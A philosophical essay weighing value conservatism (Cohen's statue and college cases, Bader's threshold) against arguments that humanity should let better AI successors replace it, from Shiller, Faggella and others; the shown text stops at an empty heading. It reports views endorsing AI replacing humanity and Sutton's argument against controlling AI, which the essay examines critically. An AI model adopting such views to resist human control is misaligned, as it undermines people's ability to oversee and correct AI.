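# Conservatism about Existing Value as a Reason to Keep Human Values over AI Successors

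## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Conservatism about value is the view that there is some reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. It is unrelated to party politics. Philosophers have discussed it mostly in relation to works of art, old colleges and personal attachments, but it can also be applied to humanity. AI successors are artificial systems that would take humanity's place and its control of the future, and successionism is the view that humanity should accept or welcome replacement by suitable ones. If such systems could have better lives or better values than human beings, a successionist sees little reason to resist replacement. A conservative about value may answer that humanity is valuable and already exists, which gives us some reason to keep it.

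People outside philosophy argue about this too. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider report that at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google cofounder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, first thought this was an unbridgeable difference in values, then noticed that he could agree with either side, depending on how he imagined the future. In his optimistic story, the machines have recognisable hopes, make art that humans could not understand, argue about politics and remember their human ancestors fondly. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious system with a single pointless goal kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Two people arguing about succession may be imagining different futures, so it helps to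 fix a single case.

### The handover

Suppose humanity can hand the future to AI systems painlessly and by consent. Everyone alive understands the proposal. The last human generation lives out full and comfortable lives, has no children, and leaves the Earth and whatever lies beyond it to the successors. The successors are many conscious individuals, not one hive mind, and they have projects and attachments of their own. By a standard the humans accept, the successors have somewhat better lives and values than humans do. What reason could there be to decline?

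Nobody in the handover dies early, suffers or uses force, which rules out some easy reasons to decline it. The lack of force is especially important. Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably just as conscious, yet he bets that even Page would side with the humans. He explains this by saying that the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property, and adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not want to replace humans by force. Nobody violates those rights in the handover, so any reason to decline it must be based on something else.

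Consent matters less to the question. It removes the complaint that someone imposed the handover on the rest, but knowing that the vote will be free doesn't help a person decide how to vote. The word "somewhat" matters because a vast improvement might outweigh any loyalty to what exists, and with no improvement there would be little to discuss.

Doubt is also a good reason to refuse a real offer. It may be impossible to tell whether a machine is conscious or whether its values are what they appear to be, and Alexander himself expects that successors he would be comfortable with will not appear by default. The handover is deliberately defined to exclude such doubts. A person might turn down every actual proposal out of caution and still think humanity should step aside in the ideal case.

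### Three things that "keeping human values" can mean

Many people who would decline would say they want to keep human values. That phrase can mean human beings themselves, the things humans value (art, friendships, institutions), or human ways of valuing, such as grieving over a loss, becoming attached to a place, or caring about fairness when one has no personal stake.

Any of these could continue without the others. Human beings might survive for a million years and come to care about nothing that people care about today. AI caretakers might maintain every cathedral and keep every orchestral score in print without caring about either. Or all humans and their artworks might be gone while the successors grieve and form attachments much as humans do. Friendship is hard to classify here because the word covers both a particular relationship, which ends with the two people in it, and a practice,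 which machines could continue if they can have friends.

So an argument for keeping one of these need not support keeping another. If a cathedral deserves preservation, humanity has a reason to appoint a good caretaker, and the best caretaker might be an AI system. Showing that grief and loyalty are worth having does not yet show that the creatures that have them must be human. Even the two philosophers whose work bears most directly on the handover start from different places. G. A. Cohen starts from valuable things that already exist, and Samuel Scheffler starts from the idea that what people value depends on a human future.

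### Kinds of value and kinds of reason

A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable for its effects, like a bus ticket, which nobody has reason to keep once the bus has gone. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Most people would say this of an evening with an old friend, even if the evening also led to a job.

Many writers call value of this second sort "intrinsic value", as the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* does. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) separates the terms, so that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, while its final value is whatever value it has for its own sake. Suppose a daughter has a letter from her dead mother and an atom-for-atom copy of it. The two have the same internal properties, yet she may treasure the letter for its own sake and care nothing for the copy, because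 her mother wrote only the letter. If she is making no mistake, a thing's history can contribute to its final value, and a replacement with equal intrinsic value may have less final value. Value of this kind may also belong to more than individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, some philosophers find intrinsic value in certain animal species, which leaves open the possibility that humanity as a species might have some.

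Impersonal value counts the same wherever and in whomever it occurs, so an equal amount elsewhere makes up for a loss. For example, a charity that considers only impersonal value has no reason to prefer curing ten children in one village to curing ten equally sick children in another at the same cost. Few people think about marriage this way. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) offers what he admits is a cliché: one should love one's spouse as they are, and not be ready to trade them in for someone similar with slightly better features.

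If only impersonal value bears on the choice, and the standard that the humans accept measures all of it, then humanity should go ahead with the handover. Anyone who declines therefore has to claim either that the standard leaves out some value or that some reasons do not come from amounts of value.

Conservatism about value offers only a pro tanto reason to keep human values, meaning one that counts for something but that other reasons can outweigh. Street (2006) points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that the pain of having a tooth drilled is a good reason to stay away from the dentist, though good reasons for going may outweigh it. Similarly, a person could accept conservatism in full and still vote for the handover to AI successors.

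It also matters whose reason it is. An agent-neutral reason holds for anyone in a position to act on it, whereas an agent-relative reason holds for a particular person or group because of their own relation to something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the distinction, in a form that goes back to Thomas Nagel, with a phone call to a friend. There are two principles that might lie behind the reason to call:

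- For every person *p* and action *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For every person *p* and action *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Under the first principle, which is agent-neutral, the friendship doesn't matter in itself. Calling a stranger would be just as good if it cheered the stranger up as much. The other principle is agent-relative because its condition also mentions *p*, so what *p* has reason to do depends on who *p*'s friends are.

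Someone might refuse the handover because humanity is *their* species. This reason is agent-relative, so a visitor from another galaxy would not share it, and neither would the successors. Someone else might refuse because the end of humanity would be a loss from anyone's point of view, which would give the visitor a reason too. Loyalty to existing things need not be agent-relative. If the fact that an old building exists is a reason to keep it, that reason may hold for a passing stranger as much as for the people who pray there.

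### Realism, mind-dependence and debunking

Quigley observes that nearly everyone shows some loyalty to what they already have. He thinks an account of this disposition is incomplete without a justification, since people might do better to train themselves out of it. A successionist can press this point by arguing that people's reluctance to see humanity end may be nothing more than a product of evolution, since creatures that cared about their own survival and offspring left more descendants than creatures that did not.

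How serious this worry is depends on what value is. Realism about value is the view that at least some truths about what is good, or about what there is reason to do, do not depend on any evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approvals or considered judgements. If realism is true, an entire species could agree about what matters, reflect on it at length, and still be wrong.

Mind-dependent views, which Street calls antirealist, hold that the attitudes of valuing creatures determine which claims about value are true. People can still make mistakes on such a view, because a particular judgement may not survive scrutiny in light of everything else they value.

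An evolutionary debunking argument moves from the evolutionary origin of a value judgement to the conclusion that the judgement lacks justification. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form. Let *p* be the claim that humanity's continuing matters in a way that better successors could not make up for. Then:

1. *Causal premise.* People believe *p* because they have an intuition that *p*, and evolution explains the intuition.
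2. *Epistemic premise.* Evolution does not track the truth about value.
3. Therefore people are not justified in believing *p*.

The causal premise is demanding because Kahane requires an explanation of the belief that leaves no room for any process that tracks the truth. If a person comes to a belief for bad reasons but later finds good ones and keeps believing because of those, the belief's origin no longer shows much about whether it is justified. But people eventually run out of reasons, and for their most basic values they do so early, leaving only intuition. Debunking arguments are strongest against beliefs that rest on intuition alone. Even a successful one shows only that people are not justified in believing *p*, which could still be true, and a similar argument may work against people who believe the opposite.

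Street's argument has a different target. She wants to refute realism, and she does it with a dilemma:

1. Natural selection has had a tremendous influence on the content of human evaluative judgements.
2. A realist must either deny or assert that this influence bears some relation to the independent truths about value.
3. If there is no relation, most human value judgements are probably off track, because only luck could have made them true.
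4. If there is a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, and that hypothesis loses to a better scientific explanation.
5. So realism has no acceptable account of how evolution and evaluative truth fit together.

Street supports her first premise with judgements that recur across times and cultures, such as that survival is worth pursuing, that one's own children have a special claim, and that people who help us deserve help in return. Chimpanzees seem to feel something similar when another chimpanzee has groomed them or shared food. Street thinks selection acted on crude tendencies to experience some response as called for, and that reflective judgement later built on them. She does not claim that anyone inherits fully formed moral opinions. She acknowledges that this account is partly speculative and makes her whole argument conditional on the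 evolutionary story being roughly right.

Street compares a realist who denies any relation to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by chance. A natural reply is that people can steer by reflecting on their values, which they have revised many times. Street answers that reflection always tests some value judgements against others, so if all the judgements we start with are unreliable, reflection is unreliable too.

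She offers the adaptive link account as a rival to the explanation of the realist who asserts a relation. The judgement that a favour is a reason to return it links a circumstance to a response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. That link helped ancestors to reproduce whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation needs no independent truths about value. It also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than insiders, which a realist can hardly explain by saying that the judgement behind it is true. The argument does not apply to beliefs about fires and predators, because nobody can explain why such beliefs were useful without mentioning actual fires and predators.

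Street rejects realism but does not conclude that people should give up their values. In her view, evolution supplied the starting attitudes, and what is valuable depends on how well those attitudes hold up when judged against one another. Kahane insists that debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, by which he means roughly what Street calls realism. A successionist who wants to dismiss attachment to humanity as a leftover of natural selection therefore relies on a view about the nature of value as well as a claim about biology. The successionist also has to answer the many objections that philosophers have raised since Street wrote, as Koon (2021) reports in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*.

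### Contingent values and unreliable sources

Debates about succession often fail to distinguish two complaints about human values. The first is that they are contingent, meaning that humans could have had others. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that circumstances called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not have held it against them. If humans had evolved more like social insects, each might have thought its own survival good only as far as it served the community. The second complaint is that the source of human values is unreliable, meaning that the process that produced them has no connection with the truth.

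A belief can be contingent, meaning that the person might not have held it, without being unreliable. Kahane suggests that with more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken an interest in physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, and this does not discredit his belief. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief is also contingent, but it is unreliable because the coin has no connection with the facts. A belief can also be unreliable because it varies too little. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

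A successionist may well be right that people would feel differently about the handover if they had descended from something more like ants, but that alone gives people no reason to change their minds. To have such a reason, a realist would also have to believe that evolution was a bad guide to what matters. If values instead depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, creatures with other attitudes would naturally have other values, and the humans voting on the handover can still ask whether their attachment to humanity survives being weighed against the other things they care about.

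## The case for letting better successors replace humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction so that the resources can go to them. He rules out force and suicide. People could instead have artificial children rather than natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. He thinks this would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but he does not say whether humanity would be obliged to do it, and he would not bar anyone from having natural children.

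In outline, the argument runs:

1. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
2. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, emotion and friendship.
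3. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse.
4. A gradual, voluntary extinction would cost present people comparatively little.
5. So we should replace ourselves with artificial creatures once their lives would be significantly better.

### What we owe to future generations

Many people would accept that we must not ruin the future but deny that we have to improve it. Shiller says it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for economic gain, even though our choice also affects who is born, so the people who suffer from the warming would not have existed without it. He then argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept the first premise, because no distinction between harming the future and failing to benefit it can be defended.

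Shiller questions two reasons for treating harm to future people as worse than a failure to benefit them. The first is the distinction between doing harm and merely allowing people to go without a benefit, which he finds suspect in general. The second is that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it. But if our choice determines who will exist, it can't lower the well-being of any particular future person. We can only choose between a population that fares better and one that fares worse, so a rule against choosing the worse one is already a rule in favour of the better. He adds that almost any large policy does some harm in the far future, so if benefits counted for nothing, we could hardly permit any of them.

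Perhaps history is already on a certain course, and we only have to avoid making things worse than that baseline. Shiller replies in a footnote that we may have no good way to identify such a course when the future depends so heavily on our choices. This reply seems less convincing for the handover than for climate policy. If nobody votes for the handover, people will go on having children, which is a fairly clear default even if we can't say how well those children will fare.

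### Better lives by design

The second and third premises concern what engineers will be able to do, and the handover scenario assumes both. Shiller supports the third by arguing that evolution favored traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people grow old and ill, want things they can't have, and are often cruel to one another, but a designer could leave these flaws out of our successors.

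Shiller also borrows a principle from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. If that is right, and if it doesn't matter morally whether a child is made of silicon, parents who could have a happier artificial child have a reason to choose one. The same land and energy might also support more artificial lives than human ones. In another footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the sake of artificial creatures, since wild animals lead such desperate lives. Some readers will take this as a sign that an earlier step in the argument is wrong. Shiller allows for that, saying his paper may be read as a reductio of its own assumptions.

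A conservative about value has most to say about the fourth premise. Shiller mostly judges the harm to the last generation by how its members would feel. He sees no reason they must be lonely or in despair, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. But if the end of humanity is itself a loss to the people who choose it, that loss may not be small, however comfortable they are. Shiller acknowledges that people are attached to their species but says he can find no weighty justification for the attachment. His fourth premise therefore depends on the question that conservatives and successionists disagree about.

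### The objections Shiller answers

Shiller considers three objections at length. The first is that imperfection makes human lives better, because achievement requires obstacles and a real chance of failure. He agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but thinks it very unlikely that humans have the ideal number of them. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money, for example, to make becoming solvent a greater achievement. If some imperfections are good for us, designers can include those in our successors and leave out others, such as cancer.

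Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair. Even a perfected human would also need food and a lot of space.

The remaining objection is about diversity. We protect gorillas and blue whales without thinking that their lives are as good as ours, so perhaps humanity deserves protection on similar grounds. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, and that it might be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety. He also suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities, since the value of preserving a species, if any, probably doesn't depend much on its numbers. But if there is a reason to keep those communities, humanity should not become extinct after all,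 and the question becomes how many humans to keep and who should be in charge.

In all three exchanges, Shiller treats the good in question as something successors could supply in equal or greater amounts. None of his objectors says that humanity has a claim to be kept because it already exists. He does list the view that our value cannot easily be replaced as one way to resist his conclusion. But he thinks the obvious candidate for such a value is naturalness, and he finds it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue.

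### Children, species and torches

Other writers reach a similar conclusion by comparing AIs to children. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would look after their ageing parents for a while and then make their own way as humanity faded out. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, uses the same comparison to argue against attempts to control AI. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025), he asks whether parents would want a button that switched off a child who did the wrong thing. Leaving aside whether artificial offspring would continue humanity, the comparison is imperfect because parents do not normally have children to replace everyone else's children.

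Larry Page's charge that Elon Musk was a "specieist" relies on a comparison with racism. By this reasoning, if it is wrong to favour someone because of their race, it is also wrong to favour a human over an equally conscious machine because of species. Shiller likewise groups bias towards one's own species with bias towards one's own sex or race. Even if the comparison is fair, it supports less than Page wanted. Opponents of racism want people of different races to live as equals, so someone who fully accepted the analogy might want AI systems to have rights without wanting humans to make way for them.

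Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, offers the most ambitious of these comparisons. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about a "Worthy Successor" that he organised in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella asked them to think of consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and generate kinds of bliss and value that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

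We value a torch only for its flame, so anyone who accepts the comparison between humanity and a torch has agreed that humanity has only instrumental value, like a bus ticket. That is much of what is in dispute. The comparison also makes the transfer look more complete than it would be. A flame can pass from one torch to another with nothing lost, but the successors would have their own experiences and friendships rather than inherit ours.

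A successionist can replace the metaphor with the Total View in population ethics, which ranks outcomes only by the total value each contains. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports estimates by longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If their lives were worth living, the eight billion humans alive today would add almost nothing to the total. But figures this large also weaken the case for removing humans. The more of the universe the successors have, the less they would gain from also having the Earth, so the Total View may support creating them much more strongly than it supports ending humanity.

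### Good, or only inevitable

Shiller and Faggella both think that replacement by the right successors would be good. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, who says he used to believe something similar, writes that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Sutton goes further in one respect, because when an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. Shiller's argument does not support wiping out humanity, because he excludes killing.

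Other people expect human control to end but don't endorse it. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone building AI at one of the large companies who expects a superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that he saw no way to stop this one and thought it much better than everyone dying. He is not a successionist in the sense used here, since he neither welcomes replacement nor says that anyone should.

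It is easy to move between the claim that humanity will hand control of its future to AI and the claim that it should. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, defines the new word in his title to cover both. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of developing AI as fast as possible, often combine the two. A website that Astral Codex Ten quotes describes technological progress as inevitable and also disclaims any affinity for biological humans. Guillaume Verdon, the movement's founder, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

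It can be hard to tell from technology executives' public remarks whether they favor replacing humanity. In 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, not entities to replace them, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). Musk, who described himself as a defender of humanity in 2015, posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought he was endorsing replacement. The word "success" suggests approval, but a one-line post is weak evidence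 of a considered view.

Even if the handover were inevitable, that would not be a reason in favour of it. A vote on the handover only matters if people can reject it, in which case it isn't inevitable. Believing that some AI systems will eventually take over might affect which systems people try to build, but it can't show that the result would be better than a human future.

Samuel writes that most people are not at all happy with the idea of humanity being replaced, and that the average person would probably find the symposium's answers repugnant, though she cites no survey. Shiller expects his readers to feel the same way but thinks they should set the feeling aside.

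### Evolution as a reason to distrust attachment to humanity

Shiller comes close to making an evolutionary debunking argument. He says that evolution shaped humans for survival, not well-being, and separately that creatures attached to their own existence tend to be biased in favour of their own kind. A debunker would connect the two claims by arguing that selection produced this attachment, so it is no guide to value.

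That argument would also need Kahane's condition that people have no good independent reason for the belief. Shiller tries to show this by going through the justifications for keeping humanity that he can think of, rejecting each, and concluding that only the attachment is left. The strength of the debunking argument therefore depends on whether his list is complete, and the list leaves out the reason that conservatives about value would give.

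Faggella told the symposium that we could tie our moral aspirations forever to 23 chromosomes or ask "the cosmic questions" instead. He was objecting that human biology is too narrow or arbitrary a thing to care about. Remarks like this may sound like debunking arguments, but they aren't, because they are compatible with any account of how people came to care about human biology.

Some successionists also treat evolution as an authority. Samuel describes them as believing that AI is the next step in cosmic evolution, and Verdon has a similar faith in the universe's drive. It is hard to hold this view while dismissing people's love of their own species on the grounds that evolution is a poor guide to value, because the same objection applies when evolution produces something that might replace them.

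*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) applies the question of origins to successionism itself. People who build AI while believing that it may be catastrophic are under psychological strain, and the essay proposes that cultural evolution selects for ideas that relieve it, such as stories in which the builders are heroes and the future will be good. Successionism is one such idea. This could explain why the view appeals to people in the industry, but being convenient to believe doesn't make Shiller's premises any less plausible.

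### Whether succession counts as extinction

In an essay for Salon (2023), Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes several meanings of the word "extinction". Terminal extinction occurs if our species dies out forever, and final extinction occurs if it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs if the successors lack some attribute that matters. The handover involves terminal extinction but not final extinction. Whether it involves normative extinction depends on which human attributes matter and whether the successors have them.

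Torres's 2025 paper sorts views about why extinction would be bad, and distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, being extinct is also a loss, because there would be no more happiness, art or science, or because humanity would leave important projects unfinished. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity not to exist than to continue, though most oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

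Nobody suffers or dies early in the handover, so a strict equivalence theorist would not object to it. But the same theorist would not object if humanity died out voluntarily and left nothing behind, and so has no reason to prefer the successors. Many successionists would regard an empty universe as a catastrophe. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres counts as a further-loss theorist, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Someone who agrees with him because of the happiness that would be lost might not object to human extinction if happier artificial creatures replaced us.

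The paper does not discuss successionism by name, and how to classify that view depends on what "humanity" means. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. If the successors count as descendants, replacing *Homo sapiens* with them is not human extinction, and a further-loss theorist can support it. If "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*, a person who supports the replacement is a pro-extinctionist. Torres points out that two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction while wanting opposite futures.

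In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres adopts the narrower meaning and treats successionism as one of several kinds of pro-extinctionism. Torres objects that the word draws attention away from people who reject autonomous AI successors but hope that humans will upload their minds or merge with machines, after which unmodified humans would die out. Some of these people say that posthumans and unmodified humans could live side by side. Torres finds this totally implausible, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and would have better uses for the resources that humans consume. This prediction assumes that posthumans would not be conservatives about value themselves.

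## Cohen's case for keeping valuable things that already exist

Shiller's list of possible justifications for keeping humanity leaves out one that the philosopher G. A. Cohen had already published. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes and begins to defend a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. His main argument applies to anything valuable that exists, including artificial things such as a statue or a college, so it does not rely on naturalness, the justification that Shiller considered and dismissed.

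Cohen was a Marxist who wrote mostly about equality and socialism, and he had no sympathy for the British Conservative Party. In his editor's preface to Cohen's posthumous collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2012), Michael Otsuka explains that Cohen wrote the paper in response to a proposal that All Souls, the Oxford college where he held a chair, accept money from outside sources. In March 2009 Cohen sent it to the editors of a volume of essays in honour of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and he died later that year. The paper was his last philosophical work complete enough to publish.

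The paper exists in two versions. In one, Cohen replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college, after others persuaded him to for fear that people would mock him for defending the privileges of an elite institution he belonged to. The fear was reasonable, because when Harry (2007) recommended a draft in *The Truth in Conservatism*, on the blog Crooked Timber, one commenter found it weird that Cohen praised the college's independence without mentioning surplus value, the Marxist term for the value workers produce that owners keep. Otsuka put All Souls back for the 2012 collection, and says the decision was easier because he was preserving a thing of value that might otherwise be lost.

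### The college and the statue

*Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) reports Cohen's view that the fellows of All Souls should not turn the college into a better centre for research if doing so would destroy its identity. He means identity in a looser sense than philosophers usually do, closer to what a former fellow would recognise on a visit. All Souls can keep its identity without staying exactly as it is, so his view leaves room for repairs and some improvements.

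The college is a complicated example, because people might oppose the change for many reasons, such as distrust of donors. Cohen's other main example is simpler. A person destroys a fine statue because they need to do so to make another that is merely somewhat better, and does it happily. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's complaint, which is that this person has treated the old statue as if it had only the instrumental value of "being a vessel of aesthetic value". We can set out the argument like this:

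1. The statue is valuable in itself, and not only for its effects.
2. A person who happily destroys it for a slightly better one cares about it only as a container for a certain amount of beauty.
3. To care about a thing only as a container is to treat it as a mere means to having more of what it contains.
4. That is the wrong way to treat something that is valuable in itself.
5. So there is a reason to keep the statue, and to regret its destruction, that would not exist if only the amount of beauty mattered.

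The charge may sound strange, since the person destroying the statue admires beauty and wants more of it. Nebel compares the attitude with one that some readers find in Plato's *Symposium*, where Diotima argues that the beauty of one person is the same as the beauty of another, so the proper object of love is beauty itself. A lover who accepted this would have no reason to stay with anyone in particular. Cohen makes a similar point with the lyrics of two love songs. He says each person hopes to be loved as the particular bearer of their virtues, "the bearer of them that I am", rather than as a good bearer of them.

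Cohen's argument is about someone who "happily" destroys the statue. Someone who destroyed it with great reluctance, after looking for other stone, might not be treating it as a mere container. The argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that something is wrong with an attitude than to the claim that the statue must stay. Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should not care about such things merely for the sake of their value, but doubts that this gives us a reason to keep them.

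One could also resist the example by denying that the new statue would be better. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. The old statue has a history and the new one doesn't, so perhaps the swap would lose value overall. But Cohen makes the stronger claim that there is a reason to keep the old statue even if the new one has more value after we have counted everything.

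Cohen says that his bias covers things with intrinsic value, meaning value that something has in itself, independently of its consequences. Since the term "intrinsic value" can exclude value that depends on a thing's history, Nebel restates the view in terms of final value.

### Three grounds for the bias

Cohen opens the paper with Hegel's idea that a subject becomes free when it is at home with itself in something other than itself. He keeps the idea of being at home but sets aside the part about freedom. Bader (2013), in a review of the collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, identifies three considerations Cohen offers for the bias toward existing value: particular value, personal value, and the idea that we should accept some things as given. These considerations often apply to the same thing, but they give reasons to different people and rule out different actions.

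A thing has particular value when we rightly value it as the thing it is, and not only for the amount of value it carries. Most of the paper is about this ground for keeping things, which the statue illustrates. The reason to keep the statue doesn't depend on any special connection with it, so it applies to a tourist as much as to the sculptor. But particular value gives nobody a reason to keep a worthless thing just because it exists, so the statue has to be good.

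Interpreters disagree about whether particular value is an extra quantity of value. Bader thinks Cohen intends it as one, since Cohen wants his view to be compatible with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* suggests that Cohen is describing the attitude we should take toward existing valuable things, not adding a new kind of value. If Bader is right, an existing statue contributes more to the total value than an equally beautiful one that hasn't been made. On the other reading, the two may contribute equally, but someone who considers only the total fails to value the existing statue properly.

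According to Bader, Cohen distinguishes his bias toward keeping particular valuable things from a rule against destroying them, because the bias sometimes requires people to preserve a thing and not merely to refrain from destroying it. This difference matters for the handover, in which nobody destroys anything and the last generation simply has no children. A rule against destruction might barely apply to that choice, but a reason to preserve humanity would count against it.

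The bias also applies to things that will exist in the future, which Cohen thought we can already respect or abuse. Bader takes him to mean things that will exist whatever we choose. People born after the vote on the handover don't meet that condition, because they will exist only if the vote goes against it. So the reason to decline the handover has to come from something that already exists, such as the people now alive or humanity as a whole, rather than from respect for these future people.

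Personal value is the value a thing has for someone because of its special relation to them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* gives the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress. The dress may not be especially beautiful, but a finer one couldn't replace it, because she didn't get married in it. Another woman who was in love with the groom might be glad if the dress were gone. Personal value therefore extends the bias to things that have little value in themselves, but it gives a reason to keep them only to people who have the right relation to them.

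The same paper gives an example that involves both kinds of value. A family has an old dog, Jessie, who is slow with arthritis, and a friend offers them a puppy that would be friendlier, cuter and better at playing with the children. The family could have Jessie put down and take the puppy. One reason not to is that she is their dog. Another may be that she is a valuable creature who already exists, and a vet who had never met her could share that reason.

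Cohen's remaining ground, which he treats only briefly, is that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape or control them. This can apply even when nobody replaces anything. A parent who chose every detail of a child's character before birth would not be replacing an existing child, but might still be controlling something that parents ought to accept as it comes. Michael Sandel makes a similar, well-known objection to human enhancement, criticising the drive to master our own nature. But people rightly refuse to accept many things as given, including smallpox. Cohen says only that some things should be accepted this way, so anyone who appeals to this ground has to explain why a particular thing is among them.

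All three grounds could apply to the handover. If humanity has particular value, there is a reason to keep it that non-humans could share. If it has personal value, humans have a reason of their own to keep it. And if the character of whoever inherits the Earth is something to accept as given, there may be something wrong with designing the heirs, however well they turn out.

### The bias as a threshold

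A simple rule captures the way the bias is supposed to affect decisions. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and *m* a margin greater than zero. Then:

Replace the existing thing only if *y* − *x* > *m*.

Bader states the bias in nearly this form, where the margin represents the particular value of the existing thing. The numbers that follow are only illustrative, and Cohen gives none like them.

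Suppose an existing statue is worth 100 and the margin is 20. A replacement worth 105 would add only 5, so the owner should keep the old statue. A replacement worth 200 would add 100, so the bias would not rule it out. Cohen's position is between caring only about the amount of value, which amounts to a margin of zero and would mean accepting both replacements, and holding that nobody may ever destroy a valuable thing, which amounts to an infinite margin and would mean refusing both.

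The owner who refuses the statue worth 105 gives up 5 units of value, and with this margin might give up as many as 20. Cohen writes that conservatism is an expensive taste because "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice ...". He already accepts that the world would contain more value without the bias, so pointing this out is not enough to refute him.

Under this rule, if a hundred sculptors came one after another, each offering a statue worth 105, the owner would turn them all down, but would accept a single offer of 125. The rule protects whichever valuable thing currently exists, whether or not it came first. Once the owner has accepted the statue worth 200, they should turn down one worth 215, because it would be an improvement of only 15. Bader objects that if existing things get a bonus, the replacement will get one too as soon as it exists, and it is unclear why we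 shouldn't count that bonus in advance.

It also matters whether the margin is fixed or depends on the existing thing's value, a question Bader raises. With a fixed margin of 20, a trinket worth 10 could be replaced only by something worth at least three times as much, while a masterpiece worth 1,000 could be replaced by one only slightly better. If the margin were instead one fifth of the existing thing's value, it would be 2 for the trinket and 200 for the masterpiece. If humanity is enormously valuable and the margin is proportional, successors would have to be enormously better to justify replacing it, though perhaps some would be.

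The handover resembles the cases in which Cohen is most confident, because the successors' lives and values are only somewhat better than those of humans, just as the new statue is only somewhat better than the old one. But "somewhat" is imprecise, so a successionist could accept the rule and argue that even a tiny improvement would justify replacing humanity.

### Limits that Cohen accepts

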